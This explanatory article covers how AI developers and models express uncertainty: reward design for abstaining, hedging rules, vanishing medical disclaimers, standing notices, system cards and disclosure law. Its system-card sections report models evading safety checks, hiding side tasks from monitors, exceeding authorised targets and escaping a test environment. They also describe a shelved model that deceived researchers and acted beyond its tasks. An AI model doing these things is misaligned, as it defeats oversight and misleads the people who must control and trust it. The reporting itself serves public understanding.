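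In this method, the model answers each question several times. The software subtracts the average reward for that group of answers from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread. Suppose four of eight answers are right and four are wrong. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 1, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the adjusted rewards are +1 and −1. If a wrong answer loses 9 instead, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the adjusted rewards are again +1 and −1. The division therefore removes the difference between a mild penalty and a severe one. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and refusals preserve that difference, and such groups were rare.

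He and colleagues removed the division, but a few questions with high thresholds could then dominate the training, because the penalty grows without limit as the threshold $t$ approaches 1. So they multiplied all rewards by $(1-t)^b$ and raised $b$ gradually from 0 to 1. This reduces the largest penalties without changing when answering is the better choice, because every reward for a given question is scaled by the same positive number.

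As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions that a small model trained this way declined to answer rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had clearly learned to respond to the threshold, but 81% is well short of the 90% accuracy required at the highest setting, so a user who chose that setting would get nearly twice as many errors as they had agreed to.

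### Objections to penalising errors

Yona and colleagues' main objection is that penalties can only teach a model to decline when it is unsure, and its uncertainty may not match its errors. In their simulation, cutting errors to 5% meant withholding about half of the right answers, and they think companies are often unwilling to accept that loss. They also cite research in which models learned to confess to deliberate rule-breaking but not to factual errors, perhaps because a model can't report an error it can't detect. Results from He and colleagues partly support the objection, since their model declined almost half of the questions and still missed its target.

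Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They sort answers into right, wrong and "I don't know", which treats a trivial error like a dangerous one. This sorting also works badly for a biography with 30 claims, and it leaves out hedges, partial answers and questions to the user. The ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, but that harm varies with the user and the task, so any single threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues consider this acceptable if the test states the threshold.

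The rankings' influence on developers' choices is also uncertain. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy on most tests, but not that developers train models to guess or that new scoring would change what they release. OpenAI's own comparison is some evidence against a strong effect, because the company released a model that declined half of the SimpleQA questions even though this lowered its accuracy score. Users' dislike of refusals may be the stronger pressure, and new scoring would not remove it.

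### What developers' written rules ask for

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave, including when to express doubt. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec. As OpenAI summarises them, a model should express uncertainty or ask for clarification rather than confidently give information that may be wrong. The 2025 versions also rank five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

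This ranking agrees with Fein and colleagues' standard for reward models and conflicts with how the models they tested actually score wrong answers. It also discourages needless hedging, because a hedge makes a right answer worse. But it doesn't tell a model how unsure it must be before it hedges. Suppose a hedge on a right answer costs $c$ points and a hedge on a wrong answer saves $s$. An answer with a chance $q$ of being right should then carry a hedge when

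$$(1-q)\,s>q\,c,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q<\frac{s}{s+c}.$$

If a hedge does four times as much good on a wrong answer as it does harm on a right one, the model should hedge when its confidence is below 80%. The ratio might be much higher for a drug dose and close to one for a trivia question. A fixed ranking can't account for this difference, so the model has to estimate the stakes itself.

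In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated, sounding neither more nor less sure than it is. The constitution has no ranking like OpenAI's, but it addresses excessive hedging more explicitly by discouraging deliberately vague answers and needless caveats. A model that followed OpenAI's ranking might leave out a small doubt that would not affect the user, while one that aimed only to match its words to its confidence might mention it.

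The available tests measure behaviour that these rules cover, not compliance with the rules. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer far more often than its predecessor, which is consistent with the Model Spec. But in Tao and colleagues' tests on hard factual questions, GPT-5's wording gave almost no indication of which answers were wrong, even when the researchers told it to hedge if unsure. Claude Sonnet 4 responded much better to that instruction, but it came out before the constitution, so the result is not evidence of whether the constitution works.

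## General warnings and admissions of uncertainty addressed to everyone

Some warnings about an AI system's reliability stay the same whatever the system has just written. One example is the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Another is "I'm not a doctor", if a chatbot adds it to every health answer. These warnings are easy to provide because the model doesn't have to detect its own errors. Yet one large test found that medical warnings had almost disappeared from newer models' answers. Most experiments have found that warnings that always appear have little effect.

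### The decline of "I'm not a doctor"

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) counted medical warnings in the output of models released from 2022 to 2025. They gave the models 500 medical questions based on common internet searches, and gave those that could read images 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs. Each model received each item three times. A reply counted as having a warning only if it stated that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so just telling the user to see a doctor did not count.

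| Release year | Average share of answers with a warning | Rates for individual models |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% | GPT-4 16.5%, GPT-4 Turbo 14.7%, Grok Beta 6% |
| 2024 | 7.5% | Gemini 1.5 Flash 57.2%, Claude 3 Opus 7.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% | Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.8%, GPT-4.5 0%, Grok 3 0% |

These figures are for the text questions. The yearly averages make the fall look smoother than it was. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, and Gemini 1.5 Flash probably accounts for more than half of the 2024 average. The rates for each developer are better evidence, and they fell at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

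For images, Sharma and colleagues report that the share of responses with warnings fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit their own results. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave warnings with 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type of image, and the rates for the four 2025 models average about 10%.

The researchers tested every model between February and April 2025, so they compared generations of models rather than what users saw each year. They also accessed the models through APIs, which leave out any notice on a chatbot's own website.

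Sharma and colleagues could not establish why the warnings declined, because companies don't publish how they build such behaviour into their models. They suggest that fluent conversation and user engagement may take priority. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher quoted in O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, thinks companies may be trying to win trust as they compete for users. The warnings may also have declined without anyone deciding to remove them, since training on raters' choices can remove hedges in this way. Image models that made more accurate diagnoses gave fewer warnings, but newer models tend to do both, so this doesn't show that accuracy caused the decline.

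In a later study, *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) sent 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025. Of the 908 replies, 97% advised seeing a medical professional. Grok 3, which gave no warnings in the earlier study, told patients to see a doctor in 89% of its replies, not counting advice to go only if symptoms got worse. So models may have stopped describing their own limits while still sending people to doctors. But a patient can take "make an appointment with your GP" as sound advice from a competent source, and it gives no reason to doubt the rest of the answer.

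Differences in what researchers count as a warning don't fully explain why their results differ. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of children's hip X-rays, also counted only explicit statements of the model's limits, and found them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's replies. Sharma and colleagues found them in few or none of the replies that late-2024 versions of the same model gave about chest X-rays. The wording of the request may matter a great deal. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026), ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included a disclaimer in all their answers to 25 text questions about low back pain, but in none of their answers to five questions with images. It would therefore be wrong to say that chatbots in general have stopped giving medical warnings.

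### Why a constant warning carries little information

Suppose an assistant gets 10% of its answers wrong. If every answer has a warning, an answer with a warning has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the warning appears on 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, that chance rises to 40%.

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{warning})=\frac{1\times 0.1}{1\times 0.1+1\times 0.9}=0.10$$

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{warning})=\frac{0.6\times 0.1}{0.6\times 0.1+0.1\times 0.9}=0.40$$

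The constant warning leaves the chance that an answer is wrong at 10%, the same as before the user read the warning. The selective warning raises that chance to 40%, while an answer without the warning has only about a 5% chance of being wrong.

A warning that never changes can still correct someone's belief that chatbots are always right, but only once. It is also vague, because "can make mistakes" is true whether a system is wrong 1% or 40% of the time. At most, it can get people to check everything, which is reasonable only if checking is quick.

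The medical warnings that Sharma and colleagues counted seem to have depended more on the topic than on the risk of error. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them in 80.7% of answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of answers about medication safety and drug interactions, where a mistake can be dangerous. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* directly tested the link between disclaimers and harm, using ten fictional eye cases. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer barely correlated with the share that were potentially harmful, though ten cases are too few to rule out a moderate link.

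In Reis and colleagues' study, all four models gave stronger advice to see a doctor when the symptoms were more urgent. This helps patients judge their condition, but not whether the answer is right.

Sharma and colleagues recommend including a warning in every medical reply and adapting it to the seriousness of the case. Only the adaptation would make the warning informative. If "I am not a doctor" appeared in every reply, users would learn nothing from it about any particular one.

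### Experiments with standing notices

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing a diagnosis, the students read an argument for the other one, supposedly from ChatGPT. Some also saw a prominent copy of ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

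The researchers point out that the students already gave the advice little weight, so the notice couldn't have reduced it much further. The margin of error is also wide enough to include a large effect in either direction. Because each case fitted both diagnoses, the trial couldn't show whether the notice made anyone more accurate.

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested the same notice with a misleading article that did influence its readers. Most of the 603 US adults in their first experiment read a one-sided ChatGPT article favouring trickle-down economics. Adding the notice after the article did not significantly change trust in AI-generated information or the article's influence on people's reasoning.

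A longer passage explaining why chatbots produce biased or false claims lowered trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. In a second experiment, correcting the article's claims reduced the article's influence, and combining the correction with the passage eliminated it. People can evidently become warier of AI in general and still believe a particular AI-written text.

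The main evidence in favour of standing notices comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). In this experiment, 400 people had to answer two hard logic questions from a law school entrance test and count the contents of jars in two photographs. They answered, saw GPT-4o's advice and answered again. For one group, all the advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

On the logic questions, people who saw the reminder took good advice more often (71% compared with 66%) and resisted bad advice more often (56% compared with 44%). Neither change was statistically significant on its own, but the improvement in a ratio that combines them was. On the jar task, the same ratio did not improve significantly. Final accuracy did not differ significantly on either task.

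The reminder was the same on good and bad advice, so it gave people no information about which was which. Perhaps it made them read the model's reasoning more closely. That would help with a logic question, where the flaw is in the text, but much less with a photograph in which many of the beans are hidden. The result could also be due to chance, because Bo and colleagues ran 12 tests of that ratio and only this one was significant. They also doubt that the effect would last, since people learn to ignore repeated false alarms.

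Participants in the Penn State experiment on conversational style likewise trusted false health advice no less when a small warning icon appeared beside it. Making the warning more prominent may not help. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people how much a disclaimer had influenced them and found no significant difference between small print, bold print and a banner at the top. This is weak evidence, because people who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as those who had seen one. Some participants took the disclaimers as a sign of honesty, and one became more confident in the information as a result.

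A warning's position presumably matters if it keeps people from seeing the warning. In *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory accuses Google of playing down the safety warnings on the AI-written medical advice above its search results.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews this research and concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures studied. It finds that telling people where a system tends to fail is more promising. In one reviewed study, such descriptions helped people catch errors in three kinds of task.

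### Official figures published with their uncertainty

Statistical offices also admit uncertainty to the public, and their statements can be much more exact than "can make mistakes". *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested how people react to these admissions in four online experiments with 4,249 participants and a trial on the *BBC News* website with 1,531 readers.

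In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave the number of unemployed people as 1,484,000. Some participants also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it could be somewhat higher or lower. The averages below are on seven-point scales and cover all three topics.

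| | Figure alone | With a range | With a verbal statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty of the number | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the writers of the report | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The verbal statement lowered trust in the number by a full point and trust in its source by about a third of a point. The range had no clear effect on either. When van der Bles and colleagues combined all four experiments, ranges lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for verbal statements. Verbal statements lowered trust in the source by 0.21 standard deviations, while ranges lowered it by 0.03, which could be chance.

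Trust also hardly fell in the third experiment, where people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a very wide range of 17,000 to 215,000. The small gap between 1,413,000 and 1,484,000 may therefore not explain why the other range did so little harm to trust. A range does at least set limits, while "somewhat higher or lower" leaves readers to imagine how wrong the figure might be.

Small changes in format also affected trust. Writing that range as "116,000 (±99,000)" lowered trust in the number by about half a point, even though the limits were the same. Giving the range without the central figure lowered trust by about as much. The word "estimated" did not lower trust, but apparently only because people did not take it as a sign of uncertainty.

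The fourth experiment was about migration, a more divisive topic in Britain. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else.

In the BBC trial in October 2019, readers of a real article saw one of three versions of the unemployment rate: "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Those who saw the range found the figure slightly more uncertain than those who saw the plain number (3.56 compared with 3.31), but they trusted it no less and thought the statisticians just as trustworthy and competent. The trial didn't test an explicit statement such as "there is some uncertainty", which had reduced trust the most online. Its participants had also chosen to answer a survey and already thought highly of the statisticians.

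Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same when they tested COVID-19 figures with 10,519 people. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source. Averages like these can hide opposite reactions. According to the 2019 review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25% and 49% of participants in earlier research saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

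### Blanket and specific admissions by developers

A developer's public warning that "our assistant can make mistakes" uses the kind of vague wording that most lowered trust in official figures, and it doesn't help users find the mistakes. A more useful statement would be "In our tests, 15% of answers about drug doses were wrong (between 13% and 17%), compared with 1% of answers about historical dates."

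Suppose someone asks this assistant 50 questions of each kind and has time to check 50 answers. She can expect eight errors, 7.5 of them in the doses. If a blanket notice leads her to check answers at random, she will find four errors on average. If she knows the two error rates, she can check all the doses instead and find 7.5 on average.

The research on official figures suggests that giving the range of 13% to 17% would do little harm to trust in the developer, but it doesn't suggest the same about the 15% error rate itself. A statistical office that gives a range is admitting the limits of a survey, while a developer that publishes an error rate is admitting a fault in its product. People might well trust the assistant less as a result, and they should when asking about drug doses. Error rates also apply only to the questions tested and go out of date when the developer changes the model.

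A common objection is that blanket notices do little for users because they exist mainly to protect companies from lawsuits. That motive could also explain why companies let warnings disappear from individual answers, if a notice on the website or a clause in the terms already protects them legally. In a report by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic said that it trains Claude to acknowledge its limits on medical questions and that its usage policy requires a qualified professional to review AI-assisted medical decisions. Few people who ask a chatbot medical questions will have read that policy.

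Blanchard and colleagues think disclaimers give limited legal protection. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case about misleading information from an airline's chatbot, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The decision did not depend on a notice like ChatGPT's, so it is only indirect evidence of how a court would treat one. Blanchard and colleagues also point out that companies that post disclaimers usually advertise the same systems as reliable, which can undo any caution the disclaimers create.

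Legal risk may discourage companies from making more useful admissions. A published error rate for drug doses would help users decide what to check, but it would also be evidence that the company knew about the problem. A cautious legal department might therefore prefer a general warning that the system "can make mistakes".

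## What developers publish about limitations and risks

Developers publish detailed findings about their models' faults, mostly in system cards, which are released with the models and can run to hundreds of pages. The format grew out of the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a short form for recording a model's intended uses, test results and limits.

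OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on the training of two models, Astra and Sol, their use inside the company, dangerous capabilities and safeguards. It also includes ratings of the models' most dangerous abilities. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but rated only Astra High for AI self-improvement. These ratings concern the damage a model could help cause, so users can't learn from them how often it gets a date or a drug dose wrong.

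### The card for Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, runs to more than 200 pages. The two names refer to one model. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Anthropic gives Mythos, with looser safeguards, only to people and organisations it has vetted. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Its four-page summary includes these limitations:

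| Subject | What Anthropic reports | How it words its doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Declines less often than Mythos 5, and gives more right and more wrong answers | Net score slightly lower, "within error bars" |
| Honesty | More often follows instructions to assert things it knows are false, if it judges the harm to be low | – |
| Evading controls | Worked around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions | – |
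| Biological and chemical weapons | Could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but can't replace rare experts | "some uncertainty" |
| Influence campaigns | A version without safeguards scored in the range linked to a risk threshold | "inconclusive" |
| Monitoring | Among the most capable models tested at completing hidden side tasks undetected | "weak evidence" that it is harder to monitor |

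The 0.01% rate is the only number in the summary that measures a limitation. It allows for up to 100 cases in every million completions and counts only those that Anthropic's monitoring caught. The true rate could be higher, since Anthropic also found the model unusually good at hiding side tasks.

The result on factual questions matters most to ordinary users, but a net score doesn't fully show it. If the new model answers ten questions that the old one would have declined, and gets five right and five wrong, a score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones stays the same, but the user has five more false answers to catch.

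Anthropic explains some of its doubts better than others. It calls the influence test inconclusive because the targets were simulated rather than human and because the test appears saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished. An outsider can judge those reasons and design a better test. The summary gives no probability or range for the "some uncertainty" about weapons. That wording is almost the same as the vague statement that lowered trust in official figures the most in van der Bles and colleagues' experiments. Anthropic could have given its estimate of the chance that the model had already passed the higher threshold, so that outsiders could compare it with their own.

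Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe from "very low" to "low", because recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Readers may disagree about what "low" means as much as they do about "probably". The card also has separate sections on the blind spots of Anthropic's automated behaviour tests and on the reliability of its alignment assessment as a whole.

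Anthropic's card for the next version, 5.2, describes an exercise in which teams used the model on hard biological and chemical problems (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Of the 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would otherwise have taken 15 working days. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because it overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

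Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews each major system card, agrees with Anthropic's decision that the model had not reached the higher biological threshold, but he argues that Anthropic should make clear what result would have changed that decision. Without that information, readers can see the scores rise from model to model but can't predict when Anthropic will act on them.

### What reaches users

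People who hear about a new model are more likely to read its launch page than its card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with achievements, including solutions to two open problems in black hole physics, and covers safety and alignment in the fourth of five sections. OpenAI's launch page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, covers them just before the prices. In the app, users usually see at most a standing notice that the system can make mistakes.

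The same result can seem quite different on a launch page and in a system card. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for an earlier model, OpenAI calls Astra its "most aligned model" and cites a test of whether models exceed their permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the product's safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and six days later added a caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

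The caution is right for two reasons. One is arithmetic. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials, its chance of passing them all is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still produce a perfect record at least 5% of the time is therefore

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A model with a measured failure rate of 0% may still fail. After 100 trials without a failure, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, and after 1,000, about 0.3%. These estimates apply only to tasks like those in the test. The model may behave differently on unfamiliar tasks or when it doesn't detect that it is being tested, and more trials of the same kind wouldn't reveal this. Someone who read only the 0% figure would probably delegate more to the model than someone who had also read this caution.

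A card can also contain facts that users could not discover from the product. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed in the 319-page card for Claude Fable 5 that it had made the model less effective at helping people develop competing frontier models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to the passage the next day and credited Jonathon Ready with spotting it. As the title suggests, users would get a worse answer with no sign of the change. This is the reverse of a hedge, because the developer knows the answer is less reliable but the wording doesn't show it.

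Anthropic changed the safeguard within two days of publication. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 records the change in a changelog dated June 11. The revised safeguard passed such requests to one of the company's Opus models. The timing suggests that criticism played a part, though Anthropic may have had other reasons.

### How complete disclosure is

The cards for Claude and GPT models are far more detailed than what most developers publish. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues looked for 45 kinds of information about each of 30 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as browsing or coding with little supervision. They found no public information for 198 of the 1,350 fields, or about 15%. That share is low partly because many of the fields cover basic facts that any company would advertise, such as what the product does. Safety information was missing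 more often. Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card, and developers had published no internal safety test results for 25.

A card for the underlying model doesn't fill this gap. An agent can send emails and spend money, so an error that would produce a false sentence in a chatbot can cause a wrong payment. The product's developer may also have added tools and instructions that the model's developer never tested. The index records only what companies published, so some of the 25 may have private test results.

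Small developers document even less. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues examined nearly 460,000 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share a model, and extracted only about 3,000 distinct mentions of risk. Developers wrote mostly about technical problems such as bias, and little about fraud and manipulation, which are common in records of real incidents. *RiskRAG* (2025), by several of the same researchers, found that only 14% of model cards mentioned risks at all, and that 96% of those used text copied from a small set of other cards.

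A copied risk section, like a notice that never changes, can't show users which model is more likely to fail.

US public companies must describe the main risks to their business in annual reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 30,000 of these reports. The share that mentioned AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, but many of the passages were generic or gave little detail about how the company was responding. The risks mentioned most often were legal and competitive. That focus is partly what the law requires, since the filings are meant to warn investors about losses, not users about wrong answers. But the filings also suggest that fear of lawsuits can increase disclosure without making it much more useful.

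Broader rankings are harder to interpret. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, grades companies in its AI Safety Index, and none of the eight companies in the December 2025 edition scored above C+. But the grades also cover safety plans and governance, so a company could publish everything and still get a poor grade. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* measures disclosure more directly. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers changed the companies and the questions.

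### What the law requires

Until recently, system cards were entirely voluntary. The main rules in December 2026 are these:

| Rule | Who it covers | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with further duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | A public report with each new model and, from the larger firms, a public safety framework | In force since January 1, 2026 |
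| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A public safety framework, and reports of serious incidents to the state within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models such as GPT and Claude | Technical documents for regulators, information for business customers and a public summary of training data | Duties since August 2025, Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
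| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of systems for uses such as hiring and credit | Instructions that state accuracy and known limits | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| White House accord | Six companies | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Voluntary, with a deadline of December 31, 2026 |

California's SB 53 comes closest to regulating how developers express uncertainty. It forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The rule exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

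Under the rule, a company that calls a risk negligible while its own tests suggest otherwise could break the law. But a company can comply by being vague, because "we hold this judgment with some uncertainty" is very hard to prove false. The rule therefore discourages overstatement more effectively than it encourages precision, much as a test that only penalises wrong answers can teach a model to decline every question.

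SB 53 also leaves out most of what users need to know. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that often gives wrong drug doses might well harm more than 50 people, but in separate incidents. The law therefore does not require a developer to publish the chatbot's error rate for drug doses, although the developer may include the required report in a longer system card.

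The European Union's rule on high-risk systems would require more disclosure about accuracy. Providers would have to give their business customers instructions that include the system's tested accuracy and the circumstances in which it may fail. European lawmakers delayed this and other duties in 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the amendment moved the start to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others.

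The delay does not apply to the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Companies can meet these duties by following a code of practice the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. For the most capable models, signatories send the Commission's AI Office a full report on severe risks, but they need to publish only a summary, and only if that helps to assess or reduce the risks. In its September card, Anthropic lists the code and California's law among the rules it has to follow.

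Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026, that provides for outside auditors. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies have until the end of the year to hire an auditor and form internal safety teams, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. An auditor could check whether a card's figures are right, which a reader can't do. Whether the public benefits depends on how much of the auditors' findings the companies release, and a company can meet both deadlines without publishing anything.

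### GPT-6.1 Astra

All these public reports depend on a release, so they don't cover models that a developer tests and decides not to release. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, and the company confirmed the decision (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

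The public learned more from *The Wall Street Journal*. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises the newspaper's report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond the tasks they had assigned. The model was meant to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help, where such faults do the most damage.

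"Didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a narrow miss, but "lied, cheated" sounds much worse. To judge which is more accurate, a reader would need to know how often the model did these things, how often GPT-6 Astra did them in the same tests, and what rate OpenAI would have accepted. System cards for released models usually include at least some figures like these.

OpenAI later published cards for related models. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated October 26, covers GPT-6.1 Terra and has sections on whether that model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. The November card for GPT-6.2 has a section on what OpenAI calls "blocker deception". These cards show how models that passed behaved in areas where the shelved model, Astra 6.1, reportedly failed, but they can't show how far short it fell.

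California's law would not have filled the gap, because it requires a public report only when a developer deploys a new model. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, but the public doesn't see those. The published cards are therefore a biased sample. If a developer tests ten models and shelves the two that behave worst, readers of the eight published cards will overestimate how reliably training produces well-behaved models.

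OpenAI still deserves some credit for confirming the decision and the reason for it when it could have let the planned date pass in silence. The confirmation led to a headline that its model "lied, cheated, and accessed apps", though OpenAI had kept the model from the public because of those faults.

### What candour gains and what it costs

The most direct argument for candour is that people use a system better when they know where it fails. Someone who knows that Mythos 5.1 declines fewer factual questions than its predecessor, and gets more of them wrong, has a reason to check its facts more often. The information has to be specific to help in this way. Knowing that alignment risk is "low rather than very low" would not change how anyone uses a chatbot to plan a meal, though it might matter to a company deciding how much unsupervised access to give the system.

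Candour also lets outsiders find mistakes that the developer missed or did not want to see. The clearest example is the change to the hidden safeguard in Fable 5, which Willison and Ready could object to only because Anthropic had described it. Mowshowitz's disagreement with the 5.2 card is another example. METR, a research group that tests AI models, had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic should therefore have counted the model as crossing one of its autonomy thresholds. Whoever is right, readers can follow the dispute because Anthropic's decision and METR's estimate are both public.

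A developer that admits its limits may also keep more credibility when something goes wrong, as hesitant advisers and eyewitnesses did in the experiments by Sah, Tenney and their colleagues. By analogy, an incident involving GPT-6 Astra would embarrass OpenAI more if people remembered the 0% figure than if they remembered the caution. But those experiments concerned individuals, and customers who depend on a company's product may forgive the company more easily, or never hear about the incident.

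But a detailed card could help people misuse a model. A precise description of which safeguards fail, or of a flaw that let a model read files outside its test environment, would be useful to an attacker. Developers can usually describe the size of a risk without explaining how to exploit it. In its summary, Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit such a flaw, and rates the incident as low in severity, but doesn't explain how the flaw worked. SB 53 also lets companies remove details that would endanger public safety or reveal trade secrets, if they describe what kind of information they removed and why. Removing details can't eliminate the danger, because a malicious user can still learn which model to try from a bare statement that it helps with weapons. It also gives companies an excuse to remove embarrassing findings, which is a good reason to let an auditor see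 the full version.

A report that a model deceives its makers is much more frightening than a range around an unemployment figure, so publishing such a finding is more likely to cause alarm than the research on official statistics would suggest. The coverage of GPT-6.1 Astra shows how quickly the press can turn a safety decision into a story about a lying machine. Including figures would probably help, because readers who learn that something happened in fewer than 0.01% of cases can at least tell that it is rare. Withholding the findings is also risky, because newspapers may report them anyway, as *The Wall Street Journal* did, and people may then wonder what else the company has withheld.

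Fear of lawsuits may keep companies from publishing error rates, and it could also lead them to leave known faults out of a system card. SB 53 changes this incentive for catastrophic risks, because companies can now be penalized for misleading statements, though not necessarily for honest mistakes. California has no comparable rule for everyday errors, so leaving them out may still be safer for companies. Legal protection for error rates published in good faith might change that, but courts would have to stop companies from using it to excuse faults they could easily have fixed.

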